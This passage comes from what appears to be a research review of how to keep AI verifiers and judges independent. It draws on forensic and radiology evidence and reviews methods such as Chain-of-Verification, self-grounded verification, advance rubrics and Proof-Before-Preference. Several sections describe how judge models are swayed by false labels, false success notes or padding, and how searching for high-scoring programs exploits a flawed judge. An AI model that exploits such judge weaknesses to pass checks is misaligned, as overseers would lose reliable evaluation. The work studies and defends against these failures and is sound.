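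Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from changing model families, but their verifiers checked answers that another model had written, so every wrong answer was a mistake that model had already made. Gorbett and colleagues used statements that neither model had written. Changing families probably helps most when the alternative is a verifier closely related to the model that wrote the answer.

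Individual pairs varied widely around these averages. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs and datasets. A team therefore needs to test the pair it plans to use, and it can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask each model separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether 61 is smaller than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models get both questions wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

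### Checks from outside the model

Brilliant argues that a verifier can escape a shared blind spot by using information from outside the model, such as the output of a program or formal proof checker. He also suggests using a new session or a different model family. The experiments above partly support both suggestions, but a new session keeps all the model's misconceptions, and a different family often shares many of them.

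Song's own paper shows the difference an outside source can make. A new AI session reviewed the first draft and found 15 errors, including two places where the numbers in the abstract and the tables disagreed. It missed invented or incorrect author names in seven of the paper's 15 references, which a later session found when it focused on them. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song corrected this after checking every citation against its source.

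A tool helps only if someone uses it to check the right thing. A calculator can confirm that 25 minus 20 is 5, but this doesn't show that the ticket costs £84. Similarly, a program can pass its author's own tests even if those tests check the wrong thing.

Using an outside check on every answer may also cost too much. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence, such as the number of effective votes, can miss where an extra check helps most, which may be in a small, identifiable group of cases where one more vote could change the result. A team could therefore save its database searches or test runs for close votes, but it would miss the errors on which every judge agrees. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong.

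## Do people who check AI output make the same mistake?

Blind checking comes from fields where human experts check one another's work, such as forensic science. In one of the best-documented failures in forensic science, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. The FBI Laboratory identified it as Brandon Mayfield's. The Spanish police questioned the match in April, but the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. It released him two weeks later, after the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, examined how the error happened.

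A fingerprint examiner compares an unclear print from the scene with a clear print from a known person. Before seeing Mayfield's print, the first FBI examiner, Green, marked seven features in the Madrid print, such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two, so that a computer could search for similar prints. After comparing the two prints, he changed the type or position of five features, which made them fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's print later showed that Green had marked four of those five correctly the first time.

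Green charted 15 points of agreement. Ten of them resembled features on both Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers, an extremely unusual coincidence. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the Inspector General found little or no support for them in the Madrid print. Green had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer.

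Two colleagues then confirmed the match, knowing what Green had concluded. One of them, the unit chief, later said that his high regard for the other two examiners had biased his review. A panel of outside experts believed that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" both reviews, and recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

The Inspector General was more cautious about the other colleague, the formal verifier. The verifier declined an interview and had left no notes, but witnesses described his examination as careful. A court-appointed expert, who had no reason to protect the FBI, made the same mistake. But he knew about the FBI's match, so his agreement doesn't show what a blind examiner would have decided.

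The unit's track record couldn't settle the question either. The unit chief, in charge since 2001, had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier in thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were almost always right, or perhaps the verifiers would have approved almost anything. To find out, the laboratory would have had to test the verifiers on matches it knew to be wrong.

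Blind verification might not have caught this error, because a blind examiner would have seen the same ten similarities. The computer search had made such a resemblance more likely, since searching a huge database for the closest print also finds the closest wrong one. Similarly, training a model on a judge's approval finds the wrong answers that the judge is most likely to accept. One member of the panel had encountered 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a computer search.

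### Examining the evidence before the suspect

Blind verification hides one examiner's conclusion from another, but what misled Green was seeing the suspect's print. Linear sequential unmasking addresses that problem. The examiner first studies the unclear print alone and records what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's print. Under this procedure, Green's original seven readings would have stayed on record, and he would have had to justify changing five of them. Green's practice was to ignore his original markings once he began comparing.

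The psychologist Itiel Dror, who developed the method with colleagues, applies the same principle to other kinds of evidence in *Biased and Biasing* (2025). Investigators should start with the evidence, not with a suspect or a theory, and should see the most objective and least biasing information first. For example, a detective would watch camera recordings before reading witness statements. The FBI Laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because of the Inspector General's findings.

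In blind verification, the second examiner can guess the first one's conclusion if the laboratory sends only matches. The laboratory therefore has to include some prints that the first examiner did not match.

Good evidence suggests that forensic examiners need this kind of protection. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also cites a systematic review that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

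Changing the order in which people see evidence does not always change the result. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. Those who saw the autopsy findings first still changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances of the death. That may have been reasonable, since a wound alone often can't show whether a death was suicide or murder. Recording a first opinion gives little protection if the evidence behind it is weak.

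### How experts respond to wrong advice from an AI

People tend to favour suggestions from automated systems, a habit known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

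| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly after a right suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the drop may reflect harder cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the system was simulated, so the size of the effect may differ in real products.

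A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans that the AI had falsely flagged as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without it.

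Wrong advice can also make people look less carefully. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), reported an eye-tracking study of people reading mammograms. When the AI wrongly cleared a mammogram that showed cancer, readers spent less time looking at it, and the share of cancers they typically caught fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Tool-using judges sometimes do something similar when given a false expert note that a run succeeded.

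### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording a provisional answer, which they could then change.

| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
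|---|---|---|
| Findings reported when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only for findings on which radiologists were expected to agree.

The differences in accuracy are small and uncertain, but the AI's warning flags had a clearer effect. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and showed a red flag if the score was at least 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20 per cent of findings that scored just below this threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI reported 25 and 40 per cent, a gap of 15 points. Most of that smaller gap probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, because these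 radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate of the flag's influence on those who saw it from the start.

Recording an answer first did not take more time on average, although individual times varied too much to rule out a modest slowdown. The main drawback was that the radiologists then made very little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was 94 per cent accurate, better than either group, so they often ignored good advice.

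If the accuracy figures in the table are right, seeing the AI's output from the start raised radiologists' accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. Seeing the output from the start would therefore improve overall accuracy if the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is only illustrative because there were so few radiologists.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed difficult cases and proposed next steps with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent, which rose to 82 per cent after they saw the AI's analysis and revised their answers.

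The 3-point difference between the two orders was within the margin of error, with a 95 per cent interval from about −2 to 8 points. Doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who answered first, or 723 excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

These doctors revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, possibly because the AI explained where it disagreed with them. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the trial does not show how well they resisted bad advice, because the results don't separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI's answers alone scored at least as high as either group's, so following them would usually have helped.

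Order also affects people who have no special training. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product descriptions, AI summaries of customer reviews, and the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced opinions more when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. There was no right opinion of a product, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. The result is still a good reason to read the source before checking a summary against it.

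### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of people working with AI on a visual task seems at first to show the opposite. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the standard two readings without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

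The radiologists saw some of the AI's results before forming their own view, and others only afterwards. Two earlier papers on the trial explain the procedure: *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Information | When the radiologist saw it |
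|---|---|
| The AI's risk score, from 1 to 10 | From the start, for every mammogram in the AI group |
| The AI's marks on suspicious areas | After a first reading without them, and only for scores of 8 to 10 |
| The first radiologist's assessment | Available to the second radiologist from the start, with or without AI |

Showing the risk score early was deliberate. Hernström and colleagues describe it as a "beneficial bias", meant to make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and slower to raise an alarm when it was not. Unlike the random scores shown to judge models, this score was informative. In earlier studies of the same AI, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening were in the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores, so these cancers were at least 60 times as common in that tenth as in the other mammograms.

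The radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings. For the riskiest 1 per cent of mammograms, they were told to call the woman back unless the warning was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9 per cent of this group. That figure doesn't measure how often a low score led them to overlook a cancer. The AI group had no more cancers between screenings than the other group, which is encouraging on that point.

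The trial is strong evidence that the whole procedure works, but it can't show whether seeing the risk score early helped, because the AI group also differed from the standard group in other ways. Most mammograms in the AI group were read once instead of twice, which cut the total number of readings by 44 per cent, and radiologists also had the AI's marks. To test the effect of seeing the score early, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI and the same number of readings, but hide the score from one group until the radiologists had made a first decision.

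Comparisons with other trials can't settle this either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. Detection rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the trial that showed radiologists the risk score. Hernström and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's results early may partly explain their larger gain, but they point out that the two trials used different software.

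Another design keeps the human readings independent. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a meeting where everyone could see all the results. A clinic that works this way has a record of what its radiologists found unaided, so it can count the cancers that only they or only the AI detected. The Swedish procedure was designed to produce the best decision about each woman, and it leaves no record of what radiologists would have found without the risk score.

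### People remember, but a model can start afresh

People and judge models are both easier to sway when they are unsure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the odds that a person would switch fell by about 42 per cent for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. Owusu and Feldman found a similar pattern when they gave models irrelevant numbers.

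Skill may affect people and models differently. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, whereas Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of four tool-using judges, was the most likely to abandon a correct verdict. Some reasons people have for agreeing, such as reluctance to contradict a supervisor, also don't apply to models.

The clearest difference between people and judge models is memory. A model has no memory of earlier sessions when it starts a new one, so researchers can have it assess the same answer with and without exposure. Someone who has seen a diagnosis can't choose to forget it, so researchers have to use different people or different cases, or wait long enough for the memory to fade.

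People also carry trust from one case to the next. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's first ten suggestions were correct, which may have made the first wrong one more convincing. But experience with earlier cases can also help. In the Swedish trial, the gain in cancer detection was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, partly by seeing which of its warnings turned out to be right.

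A model with no memory of earlier answers can give an independent one only if nobody shows it those answers first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it seems to have used them anyway. Sending the case alone, and the doctor's answers only after the AI had replied, would have prevented this.

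## Which procedures keep the evidence independent, and how well do they work?

Warnings alone are unreliable, so it is safer to split the check into separate prompts and leave the candidate answer out of the prompts that gather evidence. Reference-guided grading does this for questions with one short answer, but long texts, agent runs and open-ended requests need other procedures. The main ones differ in what the verifier writes first and what it has seen before writing it.

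| Procedure | What the verifier writes down first | What it has seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers to questions about single facts | Those questions, which come from the draft |
| Self-grounded verification | A description of success | The task and the opening screen |
| Criteria fixed in advance | A list of requirements | The request |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Notes with supporting quotations | Everything, including the candidate answers |

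### Answering questions about a draft without seeing it

A model that makes mistakes in a long answer can often get the same facts right when asked about them one at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure on this with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
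3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft, the questions and the new answers, and writes a corrected version.

In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. The second step produced the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answered Chicago and left her out of the final list. The draft determined which question to ask, but the question did not mention New York.

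The researchers used the model Llama 65B to compare three versions of the third step on 56 questions that asked for people with a given profession and birthplace. Precision is the share of the listed names that were right.

| Version | What the model sees while answering the questions | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | No checking | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
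| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The joint version produced more than half of the improvement, even though the model could still see its draft. Hiding the draft then removed about 17 more wrong names across the 56 lists, along with about two right ones. This suggests that seeing the draft did some harm, but the test was small and the researchers gave no margins of error. The factored version did slightly worse than the two-step version here and slightly better on a harder set of lists (0.22 against 0.21), so there is little evidence that answering each question separately matters.

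All three versions also deleted about a third of the right names. The losses were smaller when the model wrote biographies. An automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9 per cent of the facts in the drafts, 60.8 per cent after the joint check and 63.7 per cent after the factored check. When the researchers added a step in which the model compared each new answer with the draft, the figure rose to 71.4 per cent. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts in the draft to 12.3 after this added step. These figures imply that the number of right facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while wrong ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

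The comparison step helped more than hiding the draft did. A model may produce a correct independent answer and still fail to detect that this answer contradicts the draft, so the comparison is worth doing in a separate prompt.

The wording of the questions also matters. Yes-or-no questions have to state the claim, and on the harder lists they gave a precision of 0.19 in the factored version, compared with 0.22 for open questions.

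Chain-of-Verification needs more prompts as the number of facts grows, although they can run in parallel. In these experiments the model had no search tool, so it could not correct errors about facts it had never learned. Llama 65B is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used a similar check to train models to withhold doubtful answers. Their method, VeriFY, creates each training example as follows:

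1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model reads the answer and writes a related question, such as a rephrasing of the original.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge model compares the first and second answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If they disagree, it ends with the model declining to answer.

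The examples contain some false statements because the model's first answers are often wrong. To avoid teaching the model these mistakes, the researchers did not train it to reproduce the parts containing them, but kept those parts as context.

With one version of the method, eight small models gave 34 to 76 per cent fewer wrong answers to trivia questions, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0 to 10.0 per cent of questions, and correct answers from 77.0 to 74.7 per cent.

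A simpler method, which samples several answers and declines when they disagree, did almost as well for that model, with 11.3 per cent wrong and 74.0 per cent right. It worked badly for Llama-3.2-3B, where it cut right answers from 63.5 to 32.1 per cent, while VeriFY cut them only to 62.4 per cent. Sampling also requires several answers to every question, whereas a model trained with VeriFY produces its check in a single response.

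The trained model's check is less independent than the checks in the examples it learned from, because the model writes its first answer, the related question and the second answer in a single response. The first answer is therefore in its context when it writes the rest. The results show that the model learned when to doubt its own answers, but they don't show that its later answers are independent.

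The method also teaches little about fixed misconceptions, because the researchers kept only examples in which a right answer passed the comparison or a wrong one failed it. They discarded cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which a consistency check can't catch.

### Describing success before reading an agent's record

An agent's run rarely has one correct answer that a judge could write down in advance. Self-grounded verification, the method that Andrade and colleagues developed, has the judge describe success instead:

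1. The judge sees the task and the opening screenshot, and describes in broad terms what a good run would involve.
2. The judge sees the task, its own description and the full record of the run. It then reasons about the run and labels it a success, a partial success or a failure.

Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind. In the first step, the judge might write that the agent should sort or compare the prices. That would make it harder for the judge to approve an agent that bought the first search result.

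The method is meant to reduce agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues measure this bias by the share of failed runs that the judge recognises and by the average difference between its verdicts and the correct ones, which shows whether its mistakes lean towards approval. For GPT-4.1 Mini, wrong approvals exceeded wrong rejections by a margin equal to 37 per cent of all runs. In their summary, the researchers put the lowest rate of failure detection at 50 per cent, but some of their results for individual models are lower.

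| Judge | Failed runs recognised: ordinary check | Self-grounded | Successful runs recognised: ordinary check | Self-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

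GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most. The share of failures it recognised rose by 25 percentage points, and the share of all runs it judged correctly rose by 14. If 40 per cent of runs succeed, which is close to the rate in this experiment, the share of its approved runs that are successes rises from 52 to 64 per cent, but over a third are still failures.

Other methods helped much less. On web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 44 per cent of failures when it gave only a verdict and 47 per cent when it reasoned first. A majority vote of eight verdicts raised this to 48 per cent, criteria written for the benchmark to 53 per cent, and the model's built-in reasoning mode to 55 per cent. With self-grounded verification, it recognised 71 per cent. Agreement bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs that varied the labels, the rating scale and the order of the criteria.

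False rejections of successful runs rose by 1 to 6 percentage points for 13 of the 14 judges tested. Earlier results on the project page by Andrade and colleagues show a larger increase for Gemini 2.5, from 11 to 25 per cent. Some of these rejections are arguably correct. The benchmark's scripts accept an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the cheapest, but a judge may reasonably reject the run if the agent never compared prices.

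False rejections did little harm when the agent could try again. In one experiment, a verifier reviewed each web task when the agent thought it had finished, and sent back comments if it disagreed. It wrongly rejected a good run in 7.4 per cent of tasks, but the agent still finished successfully in all but 0.8 per cent. A wrong rejection would matter more if the verdict were final. The agent completed 45 per cent of tasks without a verifier, 46 per cent with an ordinary one and 54 per cent with a self-grounded one. The ordinary verifier raised token use to 1.5 times the agent's normal level, and the self-grounded one raised it to 2.2 times.

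Keeping the two steps separate seems important. Andrade and colleagues report that the method works less well when the judge writes its description and evaluates the run in the same prompt, because the description tends to follow what the agent did. Even with separate prompts, only the standard is independent, because the judge still takes its evidence of what happened from the record. It may also misread a screenshot or interpret an action generously.

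### Fixing the criteria before reading the answers

For essays, advice and other open-ended work, a judge can write a list of criteria, often called a rubric, before it reads any answer. If it writes the criteria afterwards, it may choose ones that the answer happens to meet.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer looked better. For each request, people wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer. Some criteria were only implied by the request. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

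Models were much worse at writing such criteria and often missed what mattered. Judges were about 27 percentage points less accurate with the models' criteria than with the human ones. Exposure to the answers can't explain the gap, because both kinds of criteria came from the request alone.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, found a way to close most of this gap. They argue that models tend to write criteria such as clarity and completeness, which good and bad answers may both satisfy. Their method learns more specific criteria in three steps:

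1. A model sees pairs of better and worse answers to past requests, and writes criteria that distinguish them.
2. Training gives each criterion a weight and learns which criteria suit which requests. The model then writes further criteria for pairs that the system still ranks wrongly or with little confidence.
3. For a new request, the system selects six criteria from the resulting collection, using only the request. A judge then applies them to the answers.

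The table shows how often the open model GPT-OSS-120B picked the better answer in the RubricBench pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the request | 59.0% |
| Selected from the learned collection | 82.8% |
| Written by people from the request | 83.1% |

Writing its own criteria first helped this judge only a little and slightly reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy, from 61.1 to 60.3 per cent. The learned criteria did far better, and they were still independent of the answers being judged because the system had developed them from answers to other requests. Some of the gain may come from similarity between the training and test data, since both drew on a collection called HelpSteer3. The researchers removed training examples that shared long passages with the test, but this would not remove examples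 that were similar in other ways. The learned criteria were also clearly worse than human ones on safety questions, with 83.8 per cent accuracy against 92.5.

Some systems show sample answers to the criteria writer to make its criteria more specific. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the answers that the judge will later grade, with an instruction not to repeat them in the criteria. Seeing the answers could reveal useful differences between them, but it also lets a mistake they share influence the criteria. In a test by Sun and colleagues, one method that draws its criteria from sample answers reached 57.6 per cent on the same pairs, slightly below criteria written from the request alone.

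A judge can also learn to plan its evaluation before carrying it out. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) created training examples in which a model wrote an evaluation plan from the request alone, then saw the two answers in a second prompt and followed the plan. They trained the judge to prefer plans and reasoning that led to correct verdicts. Their system, EvalPlanner, scored 93.9 on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, compared with 84.0 for the Llama model they started from.

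This does not show that writing the plan blind caused the gain. After training, the judge receives the request and both answers in one prompt, so it can see the answers while it writes the plan. The researchers also did not compare blind plans with plans written after reading the answers. In a smaller test, most of the gain came from training on contrasts between good and bad reasoning. A judge trained to give only verdicts scored 86.2, and one trained to imitate good plans and reasoning scored 86.8. Further training on the contrasts raised the second judge's score to 90.5.

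When a system revises its work, fixed criteria also prevent the judge from changing its standard to favour the revision. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a model writes criteria from the problem, ranks several solutions, repairs the best ones and ranks the results by the same criteria. The full procedure was more accurate than choosing among the original solutions in 9 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in 3 and equal in 4. The experiment did not test how much of the difference came from keeping the criteria fixed.

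### Writing down the evidence before scoring

Proof-Before-Preference, which Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) describe in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, protects a later stage of judgment. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It sees the document and both summaries, and writes notes on their accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It supports each note with a passage from the texts, and gives no verdict.
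2. It scores each summary on each criterion, using only those notes. It can't change them or add new evidence.
3. It adds up the scores and chooses the better summary, or declares a tie.

The judge reads both summaries before it writes its first note, so its evidence isn't independent of them. The procedure is meant to stop irrelevant labels, such as a false statement of which system wrote a summary, from changing the verdict. With the published prompt, the judge can see even these labels while it writes its notes, so the protection comes from preventing later changes to the notes.

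The researchers built a set of 1,000 summaries and used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In most tests, the judges compared two summaries in which the same model had expressed the same content in different words, so the right verdict was a tie. In one test, the researchers first gave the summaries false labels and then revealed the true ones.

| Method | Declared a tie when there were no labels | Changed its verdict when the labels changed |
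|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | Almost never | 76–85% |
| Reasoning through the four criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 5–22% |

Reasoning through the criteria helped judges recognise equal summaries, but the labels still affected their verdicts. The reasoning also made judges more vulnerable to padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14 per cent of verdicts moved in its favour under this method, compared with 4 to 11 per cent for a direct verdict and at most 2 per cent for Proof-Before-Preference.

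These results show that locked notes make verdicts more stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. The main tests used summaries of equal quality, so they could not show whether the method helps a judge choose the better summary. Tapwal and colleagues also gave no confidence intervals and did not measure the extra cost. The evidence would be independent of the summaries only if the judge listed the document's main facts before reading either one. That would combine locked notes with the approach of Andrade and colleagues.

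### When the verifier's own answer is wrong

Gozel repeated the experiment of searching for programs that a judge would score highly, but this time the judge wrote its own program before scoring any candidates.

On the task of merging intervals, this change eliminated high-scoring faulty programs in both runs. On a second task, reading lengths of time from text, the number of high-scoring faulty programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, out of 96 in each run. The judge's own program accepted badly formed text that it should have rejected, so the judge rewarded candidates that did the same. In one run, the final programs got the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's program.

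A test costing about 15 pence gave some warning of this. Gozel asked the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to solve each of four tasks three times (12 calls in total) and ran hidden tests on its programs. The judge failed all three attempts at the second task. It also failed most of its attempts at merging intervals, yet the program it wrote for the actual check was correct. Three attempts are therefore enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to measure reliability precisely.

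The verifier's reliability determines what a mismatch means. Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidate answers are right, the verifier's errors are unrelated to the candidate's, and two wrong answers never match.

| | Verifier right 90% of the time | Verifier right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 370 | 580 |
| Candidate right, verifier wrong | 70 (19%) | 280 (48%) |
| Verifier right, candidate wrong | 270 (73%) | 180 (31%) |
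| Both wrong | 30 (8%) | 120 (21%) |

Rejecting every mismatch would discard 70 right answers with the stronger verifier and 280 with the weaker one. When the weaker verifier and the candidate disagreed, the candidate would be right more often. A mismatch should therefore lead to another check, unless the verifier is known to be very reliable on that kind of question.

### A protocol for a factual question

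Suppose a model's biography of Ada Holm, the fictional bridge engineer, gives her birth year as 1846. The following invented protocol combines open questions, a blind search and a separate comparison.

| Step | What the verifier sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the question | The biography | Writes "When was the bridge engineer Ada Holm born?", leaving out the year |
| 2. Gather evidence | Only that question, in a new session | Searches, then records a year, the supporting passage and its original source, or "not found" |
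| 3. Compare | The recorded year and the biography's year | Uses a fixed rule to report a match, a mismatch or no result |
| 4. Settle a mismatch | Both years in random order, without saying where each came from | Looks for a source that could show which year is right |

Before the comparison, the biography can influence the check only in the first step. If swapping 1846 for 1850 changes the question in any way that hints at the year, the question needs rewriting.

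If the blind search finds 1864, the verifier should look for a record that would give the same year whatever the biography claimed, such as the parish register. Asking a judge which year seems more plausible would bring back the problem the protocol is meant to avoid. The verifier should also check that the record is about the engineer and not another Ada Holm, because a blind search can find the wrong person.

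If the register gives 1864 for the engineer, the biography is wrong. If it gives 1846, the verifier should accept the biography's year and record its own mistake, since a count of such mistakes shows how reliable the blind search is. The claim should remain unverified if no original source settles the question, or if the search finds nothing, because failing to find a date is not evidence that the biography's date is wrong.

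A match also needs a quick look at the source, in case the page had copied the biography.

### A protocol for an agent's task

Now suppose a manager asks an agent to move a meeting to the first time on Tuesday afternoon when all four participants are free, and to notify them. The agent reports that it has moved the meeting to 3 p.m. and sent the messages. An invented protocol for checking this could work as follows:

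1. **Set the standard.** The judge sees the request and a copy of the calendars from before the run. It works out that the first shared free time is 2 p.m. It then lists the conditions for success: one meeting at 2 p.m., the same four participants, a message to each of them, and no other changes.
2. **Choose the checks.** Still without the agent's record, the judge writes queries for the calendar and the mail server that would show whether each condition holds.
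3. **Collect the results.** A program runs the queries on the real systems and saves the results. The agent's own report plays no part.
4. **Give a first verdict.** A fixed rule compares the results with the conditions. Here it reports a mismatch, because the meeting is at 3 p.m.
5. **Read the agent's record.** The judge now looks for an explanation of the mismatch, and for harmful actions that its conditions did not cover. It can add a condition, but it has to test the new one with another query.

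The agent might record that someone else had booked the 2 p.m. slot before the agent reached it. This is useful for knowing where to look, but it is only the agent's account. The calendar's change history can confirm it. If the history shows a new booking for 2 p.m. made before the agent acted, the judge's standard was out of date and the run should pass, provided it met the other conditions. If the slot was still free when the agent acted, the agent made a mistake.

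The judge should keep a record of its first verdict and cite the new evidence behind any change, just as a fingerprint examiner should have to justify changing the original markings.

Sometimes the request is ambiguous. For example, one participant may have had a tentative appointment at 2 p.m., and the manager may not have said whether that counted as free. The manager should then choose between the two readings without being told which one the agent followed. Until then, the run should count as unresolved.

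## When is it better to see the answer first?

A blind check works only if the verifier can produce its own evidence. On some tasks it can't, because the candidate answer contains something the verifier would not have found on its own. A verifier that works blind on these tasks will reject good answers.

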